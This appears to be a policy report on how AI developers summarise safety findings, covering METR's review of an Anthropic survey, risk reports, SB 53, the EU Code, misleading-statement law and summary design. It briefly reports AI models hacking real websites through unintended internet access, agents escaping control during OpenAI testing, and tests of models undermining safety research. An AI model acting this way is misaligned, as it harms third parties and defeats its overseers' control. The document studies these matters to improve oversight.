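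The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The full story, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is less tidy:

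| Where the result appears | What it shows |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 people chose "unlikely"; 5 did not |
| After Anthropic followed up with those 5 | 15 people on "unlikely"; 1 never directly answered |
| Opus 4.6 system card | 5 people first gave other answers, which Anthropic attributes to a different threshold or later second thoughts |
| Body of the risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold" |
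| Executive summary | "Far from being able to fully automate" R&D; risk "very low" |

Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a no. It told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but doesn't make the answer a no. Anyone could have found the five original dissenters by comparing the risk report with the system card, but the missing answer was much harder to find because Anthropic revealed it in correspondence with METR.

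The survey had worse problems than the miscount. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Each of the 16 people surveyed would have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%. A 45% chance that a model could soon replace a researcher would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in their own percentage.

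METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work well. Its experience running randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys that ask people for such estimates.

The survey may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the company's next risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had seen only summaries of these follow-ups, but had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. METR classed the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues.

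The argument also had a gap, because a survey about replacing an entry-level researcher wouldn't rule out the possibility that Opus 4.6 could dramatically speed up AI research without automating it completely. METR gives the example of a model that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then become dangerously fast with humans still nominally in charge.

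### Right about the risk, without enough evidence

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The lack of such reports seems to be better evidence here than it was for sabotage, because a model that could do a researcher's job would be valuable, and with so many people using it, somebody would probably have noticed and said so.

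Some of that evidence didn't exist in February. Anthropic published its "very low" rating soon after releasing the model, and METR agreed in May. A policymaker who read the report in February had only the survey and some tests that had become too easy for the model. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

A correct rating is little evidence that the method behind it would have caught a problem. If the rating for Opus 4.6 was right, its poor support may not matter much for that model alone, but Anthropic will need to rate its next model too. A survey whose lowest answer is "under 50%" could produce the same result for a much more dangerous model, and the summary would again read "very low".

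Anthropic's planned corrections show that a summary can be accurate without being well supported. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had never directly answered the question, and to add "modest" to its description of the improved tools, since the original wording slightly overstated what the staff had ruled out. METR therefore wrote a second review of the report as it would read with these changes. It dropped one significant and one minor issue and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still judged the evidence for the argument inadequate. An auditor who only checked the summary against the survey would have passed the corrected version.

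METR was not fully independent in these reviews. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, though it neither did so nor made any redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR was able to publish such a critical review, which is good evidence that the arrangement worked in this case.

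### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review but hadn't. Outsiders could read the argument but had no METR review that drew on private evidence.

The report's argument about misalignment is much more explicit than those in the earlier reports. Anthropic sorts the risks by whether it already knows about the form of misalignment and whether the problem would appear in many situations or only a few. It then breaks each risk into the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

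In an invented example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe hidden problem and safeguards would fail to prevent a tenth of the harm, the expected harm is 1/10,000 of a full catastrophe. But both numbers depend on how well models can hide what they are doing. If they can hide it well, the chance of an undetected problem might be 1 in 100 and the safeguards might prevent nothing. The expected harm would then be 1/100 of a catastrophe, a hundred times as much. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be very good at hiding what they are doing, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

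Mowshowitz broadly accepted that claim for now but found several others weak or hard for an outsider to evaluate. Part of Anthropic's case was that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz pointed out that in one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

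BAE had presented unfinished work as finished. Anthropic was at least more cautious, and rated the misalignment risk "low" even though its argument pointed to "very low". This is a sensible way to handle doubts that don't fit into the argument itself, but readers can't tell from one word how large those doubts were.

The changed rating also drew attention away from the disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the higher estimate and an unreleased model more powerful than Mythos. Most other coverage did too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which described the filter disclosure, in the section on chemical and biological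 weapons, as the most serious.

In its February executive summary, Anthropic had listed these filters among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By then, the filters had been off for those chats for about nine months. Finding this out required checking whether the safeguards were running, because comparing the summary with February's full report would probably not have revealed it.

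Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic for disclosing a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld, assuming it hadn't left out anything worse.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI set out its first guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It argued that developers should have to document safety in a structured way, ideally in a safety case, before continuing to train their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

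OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aviation is a demanding standard, yet the Nimrod's safety case was badly incomplete when the aircraft's customer signed it off.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before release. The first review makes sense because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it.

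The two posts show outsiders what OpenAI thinks a safety case should contain and when a model needs a review. Evaluators working inside the company under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may see more. But to judge whether a particular model was safe enough to release, a reader would need the safety case for that model, including the claims its reviewers found weakest. If OpenAI publishes only the outcome of a review, outsiders will be in much the same position as the ministry's team in 2004, which was told the work was complete and had to decide whether to believe it.

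## What California and the European Union require of public summaries

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to tell the public something about the dangers of their models, but a summary is enough. In California, a developer can keep the full assessment to itself. In the EU, it must show the assessment to the regulator but not to the public. Unless the developer publishes more, nobody else can compare the summary with the full assessment.

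### California's transparency report

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* with basic facts such as the release date and the intended uses. A large developer must also publish the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risk, and its transparency report must summarise:

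- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
- the other steps it took to follow its framework.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition covers much less than a system card does. Of the two serious regressions in the Fable 5 executive summary, the one in biology clearly falls within the definition, but the one in self-harm doesn't. The maker of Heron 2 wouldn't have to mention dosing errors.

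A developer can put these summaries in a system card or model card. It must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but SB 53 sets no length or order for the contents, so the worst result can still appear hundreds of pages in. Legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's preamble, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The committee was worried that model cards vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others, and SB 53 leaves most of that variation in place.

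Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But these rules seem to apply only to text that a developer wrote into the document and then took out, so a developer that never put a bad result in the summary would not have to explain the omission.

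### How internal assessments became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for models they use internally. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns before the committee considered the bill on September 11, 2025. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

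As further concessions, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and added an exception for misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, which is a good reason to care about internal use. The agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, were running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A transparency report on a released model wouldn't have covered those versions.

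One argument for secrecy is that disclosing details of internal risks could threaten public safety, as legislators thought. Another is that a developer may be franker with an emergency agency than with its customers. But the public can't check whether developers are franker with the agency, and even the agency receives only a summary. From 2027, the agency will issue anonymised annual reports on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to report on these summaries.

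### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

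Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk and a *Model Report* on each covered model, and sends both to the Commission's AI Office. The Model Report explains why the model's risks are acceptable, so it is close to a safety case. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a developer to show the regulator only flattering examples.

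The developer must publish a summarised version of each document, but only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public version of a Model Report must still describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but only at a high level. The developer needn't publish this version for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed.

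| | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| California, released models | Framework, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same public documents |
| California, internal use | The framework's description of how the developer manages the risk | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| EU, under the Code | Summarised framework and Model Report, where necessary | Full framework and Model Report |

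The "high level" standard is weak. A developer could arguably meet it by writing that results were "broadly similar to those of earlier models" even if the results of one important test were much worse. The AI Office could notice the omission because it has the full report, but California's emergency agency has no full report to compare with the summary.

In late 2026, the public summaries are mostly the system cards, model cards and frameworks already discussed. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a separate document, and the contents still vary widely, from Anthropic's hundreds of pages of results to Google's much shorter cards. The AI Office's copies of Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much of a report any public version retains.

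### When a true summary breaks the law

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban should also cover launch posts and interviews, because it isn't limited to transparency reports. The act doesn't define "misleading", and no court seems to have interpreted it yet. Judges would probably look to older law on misleading investors and consumers.

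Suppose the maker of Heron 2 tests whether it will help someone make a nerve agent. The model refuses 99% of requests in short conversations, up from 97% with Heron 1, but 70% in long conversations, down from 90%.

If the launch post doesn't mention chemical weapons, that is a *pure omission*. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not warned them about a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that threatened its oil-storage business. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main federal rule against misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a *half-truth*, a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. Saying nothing to the parents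 is a pure omission, while telling them "I had dessert" is a half-truth.

So the maker takes a bigger risk if its post gives the 99% figure and calls Heron 2 safer than if it says nothing. Saying nothing still carries some risk in California, because a large developer must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments somewhere. But a summary doesn't have to contain every result, and a court would have to decide whether one without the 70% figure was still a summary of the results.

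Under the *buried-facts* doctrine in US courts, including the 70% figure in the system card might not be enough to defend the maker. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), a federal appeals court explained that disclosure is inadequate if a company obscures a fact, for instance by hiding it in a very long document or scattering the pieces so that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't put them together. A long document can still disclose a fact adequately. The maker would have a good defence if the figure were in a clear table in a chapter on chemical weapons, but not if it were in a footnote in an appendix on test methods.

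Advertising law is stricter about the short text. The Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement by the *net impression* it leaves on reasonable consumers. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed people cheques for about $3.50, with small print on the back stating that anyone who cashed one was signing up for internet service with a monthly fee. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive even though the small print was true. California's unfair competition law can also apply to true statements that are likely to deceive the public.

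Under this test, the maker of Heron 2 couldn't rely on a link to the system card if most readers of the launch post concluded that the model was safer in every respect. Surveys of what consumers took from an advertisement can serve as evidence in such cases, so a comprehension test of a launch post could matter in court as well as in research.

Risk ratings are harder to challenge, because "very low" is an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A reader of Anthropic's February rating for automated research might have assumed firmer support than a staff survey whose lowest option was "under 50%". But the Court wrote that an opinion isn't misleading merely because the speaker knew of a fact that weighed against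 it. Anthropic disclosed that it had used a survey, and METR later agreed with the rating, so a claim over the rating would probably fail.

SB 53's exception makes a claim even harder to prove. It protects a statement that was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances". A team that writes an overly favorable summary out of pride, without meaning to mislead, would meet the first condition. Meeting the second might depend on whether the team knew about the bad result and had room to include it.

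On this reading, a selective summary breaches SB 53 only if it leaves a materially false impression about catastrophic risk and the exception doesn't apply. Leaving the browser-attack result out of the Fable 5 executive summary probably wouldn't be a breach, because it is hard to connect that result to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Omitting the test of whether the model would continue undermining safety research comes closer to a breach, since that test bears on whether a model might evade control. But Anthropic's overall claim about alignment matched its main audit, and the card reports the test with its numbers.

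The Code's publication duty has no equivalent ban. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for, among other things, giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. That rule protects the regulator rather than the public. EU consumer law covers presentation that deceives consumers even when the facts are correct, but it doesn't protect a company or legislator who relies on the same summary.

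### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it made misleading statements. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it was failing to follow its own internal policies and had missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

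The suit's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can draw on violations of other statutes. If the state is right, what was happening in OpenAI's own systems contradicted its assurances about its safeguards, which is a simpler accusation than selective emphasis. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes misalignment seriously and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

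Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. The claims include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Neither state's suit seems to depend on whether a summary fairly represented a longer document.

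SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers all frontier developers, but only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Lawsuits under older laws, which SB 53 leaves in force, are probably a bigger threat to a company.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026).

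### Whether liability makes developers say less

Developers could respond to these laws by publishing less. If they can be sued for a half-truth but usually not for an omission, a cautious lawyer will advise deleting any sentence that might mislead. SB 53 limits this for catastrophic risk, because publishing nothing on that subject is a violation. But much of the most useful material in a system card is voluntary, including the results on self-harm and the simulated vending business, and a company could drop all of it without violating SB 53.

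A private lawsuit filed in November gives the lawyers another reason to worry. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, using the companies' own warnings against them. The plaintiffs call the companies frank, and cite Amodei's estimate of the danger from AI and a passage in Anthropic's prospectus warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

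But Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups argue that those warnings are correct and that the companies are endangering people anyway; they are not suing because the companies gave the warnings. Their complaint also lists incidents, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, that would have happened whatever the companies had published. A company that deleted its warnings would still face those facts, and would look more like the company Florida describes, which knew about the risks and concealed them.

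Liability does not always shorten documents either; prospectuses, for example, have long risk sections. The easiest way to fix a half-truth is usually to add the missing number. For Heron 2, that means adding the clause "but in long conversations it refused 70%, down from 90%" to the launch post.

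## Summary designs that keep adverse findings visible

Heron 2's maker could repair its launch post by adding one number. A good format would make that number hard to leave out in the first place. The cases so far suggest eight features that might help, though most of the evidence comes from outside AI:

| Feature | Evidence that it helps readers | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields instead of free narrative | Strong for comprehension | Mortgages, privacy notices |
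| Benefits and harms in one table, with absolute numbers | Strong for comprehension, some for choices | Medicines; one weaker test on AI documents |
| Required list of regressions against named earlier models | None | – |
| Equal prominence | Fairly strong that prominence matters, weak that a rule works | Company earnings |
| Confidence level and what would change it | None on readers | – |
| Page references | Weak | Privacy notices |
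| An author other than the developer | Mixed | Company earnings, a few AI cases |
| Testing on readers before adoption | Strong that it finds faults | Mortgages |

### Fixed fields and absolute numbers

Readers of Privacy Finder's standard sentences did far better than readers of layered notices, probably because a company must fill in a fixed field even if the answer is "none".

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to published test results for 5,816 AI models. Its summary view has three fixed entries for each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. If a developer hasn't reported how it prompted the model, the card includes a plain statement that this information is missing. Interviewees liked the format, but systematic user tests are still to come. Readers may start to ignore the warnings, because 96.5% of results lacked at least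 one setting needed to repeat the test. The caveat also concerns the benchmark rather than the model, so readers won't learn a model's worst result from it.

The best evidence for putting benefits and harms in a single table comes from the drug facts box, which raised the share of people choosing the better heartburn drug from about 30% to 68%. For AI documents, the only evidence comes from the impact assessment card. It led people to write emails that scored higher, perhaps partly because the marking scheme suited the card's layout.

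Readers also need a useful comparison to interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test. Readers of Google's chart could see that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about expert level.

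### Regressions, prominence and confidence

Nobody seems to have tested whether a required list of regressions helps readers. It might, because regressions are easily left out of summaries, as happened with the browser attacks on Mythos 5. The rule would have to specify which earlier models to compare against, or a developer could pick a weak one. It would also have to set a minimum size for a listed regression, because if a developer runs 200 tests on a model that is no worse than its predecessor, about five will look significantly worse by chance.

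A list would still miss changes when a test is too easy to reveal them. OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test about troubleshooting virus experiments. When the test's maker, SecureBio, used a harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A summary based only on the multiple-choice scores could truthfully have reported no change in a dangerous ability.

In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose giving each AI safety hazard an identifier, as security researchers do for software flaws. Readers could then follow a problem from one card to the next even if the developer's description of it changed.

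There is better evidence that prominence affects readers than that rules about prominence work. Investors rated a company higher when its more flattering profit figure came first. But US companies had begun to change their releases before a rule required them to show the official figure just as prominently, so the rule can't explain all of the change. AI has no official figure on which to base such a rule. A narrower rule might work, requiring a developer that gives a number for one result in an area to give numbers for the others just as prominently.

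Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research in February might have been better if Anthropic had stated its confidence level and what would change it. If Anthropic had had to list which survey results would raise the rating, someone would probably have noticed that the survey's lowest answer option was "under 50%".

### Sources, authors and reader tests

Page references do little for most readers, since few people seem to have gone from a layered notice to the full policy. They are more useful to experts who check claims for others. Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the advanced part of one version of that benchmark, a narrower achievement than a reader would infer from the label.

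An outside author lacks the developer's motive to flatter the model, but still has to choose what to include in the summary. Algorithms wrote less positive earnings summaries than managers did, while Simula's news item on Fable 5 was one-sided in the other direction. The headline figures in Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the Fable 5 card for engineering teams include the fall in successful attacks on coding agents, but not the rise in browser attacks. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words of model and system cards and set out to fit the most useful parts onto trading cards. Their card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a capability score of 99 and the model's strengths in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games.

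Reader tests have a better record. They showed the CFPB that its new mortgage form had made one question harder to answer, and FTC economists that an accurate statement about brokers' pay misled people. An AI developer could test its summary template once instead of testing every summary, using an older model's card whose worst results are well known.

### Detail on request

A summary layer relies on readers to ask for more when they need it. Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this with 32 people in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, using explanations of an AI system's training data. The explanations were short or detailed, and some used *progressive disclosure*, which reveals information in stages.

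Detailed explanations improved people's understanding, which the researchers judged from how people critiqued the system. The explanations also increased trust, and people preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure didn't effectively reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

This is weak evidence against progressive disclosure. The first author's web page reports that each person in *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) saw one of four versions, so about eight people saw each. The page also contradicts the published abstract, which is the better source, on two points. Someone who read only the page would think that progressive disclosure kept the effort of reading a detailed explanation close to that of a short one, and that people preferred short explanations.

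An earlier experiment by Anik and Bunt gave 39 people facts about a hiring system's training data, either as a story or through questions they could select. The format affected the emphasis and accuracy of their critiques. According to the project page, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), people with the questions investigated problems they already suspected and missed ones they didn't know to ask about. If that is right, a serious adverse finding belongs in the top layer, because a reader who doesn't suspect a problem won't click to find it.

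Clear explanations carry a different risk. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a simple model that predicted disease risk. One was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement, such as blood glucose. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation gave them enough information to assess and one that it didn't. For example, the bar chart could show that glucose mattered most, but not whether higher glucose raised the predicted risk.

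People did fairly well on questions that the clearest explanations covered, scoring 85% with a map of how predictions changed and 68% with the bar chart. They did badly on questions the explanations didn't cover. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average. People who read too much into the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

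Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that easier explanations are more misleading. One harder explanation misled fewer people, but the hardest, a full description of the model, wasn't significantly better than the easy ones. A firmer result is that people who understood more of the explanations' content were no better at recognising what was missing.

The researchers doubt that listing an explanation's limits would be enough. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, but they didn't test this. A system card could follow this suggestion by putting the browser result beside the coding result instead of warning readers that the summary doesn't cover every test.

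### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They use "evaluation summary" to mean the account of a single test within a system card, so the standard doesn't directly apply to the executive summary.

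For each test, a developer should report how many questions it used, how uncertain the score is, how people performed on the same task, and whether results changed under different conditions. This information has to be in the model card itself. If some of it is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it.

The card as a whole must also:

- state the developer's conclusion about risk and the evidence behind it
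- explain what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether the developer recorded this in advance
- predict how the model's performance might soon improve
- report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- describe notable uncertainties and disagreements.

Reed and two colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the standard existed. The reports were among the most detailed of the time, but there were seven criteria that none of them met, including the one on what would have changed the conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they asked the companies to check their assessments.

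STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a dangerous model could get full marks. Developers could still improve their executive summaries by borrowing its requirements about conclusions, contrary evidence and disagreements. Meeting these would take only a few sentences.

Other standards are in progress. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. The UK AI Security Institute favours report templates and explicit statements of uncertainty in its published principles. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, covering California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code.

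### The Fable 5 paragraph, rewritten

In the Fable 5 executive summary, Anthropic covers agentic safety in fewer than 70 words, without any test figures. A replacement could look like this:

**Agentic safety: failures per 1,000 attempts (lower is better)**

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Against both predecessors | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through web pages | 65 | 20 | 5 | Worse | p. 96 |
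| Harmful coding requests not refused | 98 | Just under 50 | Just under 50 | Worse | p. 87 |
| Attacks on coding agents | 4 | 0 | 21 | In between | p. 93 |
| Attacks during computer use | 5 | 3 | 51 | In between | p. 95 |

- **Fix:** Updated safeguards stopped every web-page attack in testing but are not yet in use.
- **Confidence:** High that resistance to web-page attacks got worse in this test. Low about everyday rates, because professional attackers had ten tries in each setting.
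- **Outside test:** Best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, where all three models score close to the limit (p. 91).

The summary table keeps the same rows each time so that a bad result can't disappear from the next summary. This seems practical, because Anthropic uses the same headings for coding, computer use and browser use in another system card. If Anthropic skipped a test, the row for that test would read "not tested".

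Whole numbers per 1,000 are easier to compare than 6.5% and 0.41%. Naming both predecessors also shows where Mythos 5 improved. Anthropic's phrase "in between" hid a tenfold improvement over Opus 4.8 in computer use, which a customer moving from that model would want to know.

The summary lists the worst results first, with "Worse" beside them, because 30% of borrowers overlooked a balloon payment even when its amount was on the first page. It includes the status of the fix because a company might reasonably wait for it. It also includes Gray Swan's result, since omitting it would slant the summary the other way, but puts it below the table because, unlike the results there, it measures the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

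The table is about twice as long as the original paragraph, and it could also confuse readers. Three rows cover outsiders who attack the user's agent, while the row on harmful coding requests covers users who ask for something harmful. Some readers may miss this difference, which is a good reason to test the table before using it.

### Objections to the design

Fixed fields can miss new risks. A form written two years ago might have no row for a model that silently reasons about how a grader will score it. One remedy is to revise the form regularly and require a field for the most serious finding that doesn't fit elsewhere, though the developer would still have to judge which finding that is. Developers might also focus on improving the results that have their own rows. A fixed table therefore works better as a minimum than as the whole summary.

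A list of harms could also alarm readers. In the broker experiment, a true but distracting figure drove people away from the cheaper loan. But a summary doesn't have to be vague to avoid this, since the drug facts box listed side effects beside benefits and still improved people's choices. A test of the Fable 5 table should check whether readers missed the browser regression and whether they overestimated the risk by thinking that 65 in every 1,000 ordinary web pages would hijack the model.

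Different readers also need different summaries. A hospital pharmacy wants to know about dosing errors, while a safety regulator wants to know whether a model will continue undermining research. Reuel and colleagues offer researchers and policymakers different views of the same record. A simpler view could lose the worst finding along with the jargon, so the core table should be the same in every version, with only the explanation around it changing. One version may also serve more people than expected, as the impact assessment card did for developers, compliance experts and the public.

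## How to audit a summary for selective emphasis

A developer that adopts a good template still chooses the wording, so somebody has to check the result. Researchers who look for spin in medical abstracts already compare a short text with a longer one, and a similar method should work for system cards. The auditor compares the share of the bad news that appears in the summary with the share of everything else that does.

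### Coding the two documents

1. Remove the executive summary and any chapter summaries from the full document. Give what remains to two coders who haven't seen the summary or the launch post.
2. Each coder lists the material findings and marks each one as adverse or not. One test compared with one set of earlier models counts as one finding. The coders rely on the figures rather than the adjectives, because the body of a card can be slanted too.
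3. The coders settle their differences, with a third person deciding where they can't, and lock the list.
4. Two other people look for each finding in the summary. They score it as *carried* if a reader could tell its direction and rough size, *softened* if the summary mentions it but omits or plays down its size, and *absent* otherwise.

The order matters because someone who already knows what the summary leaves out may put exactly those results on the list.

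The auditor can then calculate three numbers:

- adverse retention = adverse findings carried ÷ adverse findings in the full document
- other retention = other findings carried ÷ other findings in the full document
- gap = other retention − adverse retention

Suppose the coders list 60 material findings in the system card for Heron 2, the invented model, and mark 20 as adverse.

| Score in the summary | Adverse findings | Other findings |
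|---|---|---|
| Carried | 5 | 24 |
| Softened | 9 | 4 |
| Absent | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

The summary retains 25% of adverse findings and 60% of the others. If softened findings counted as retained, both rates would be 70%. The writer mentioned bad results as often as good ones but described them more vaguely.

The overall retention rate would not reveal the problem either. This summary includes 29 of the 60 findings, or 48%. A shorter summary with 8 adverse findings and 16 others would include only 40%, but it would have no gap between the two groups.

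### Agreement, luck and severity

The gap means little if it depends on who did the coding. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of the 60 findings as adverse and give the same label to 54. They agree 90% of the time, but two people who each picked a third of the findings at random would agree about 56% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa would suggest that the coders need a clearer definition of "adverse".

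Chance can also produce a gap. A writer who picked 29 of Heron 2's 60 findings at random would include five or fewer of the 20 adverse ones only about once in 100 tries. So this gap probably isn't due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 59 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because several findings may come from the same test.

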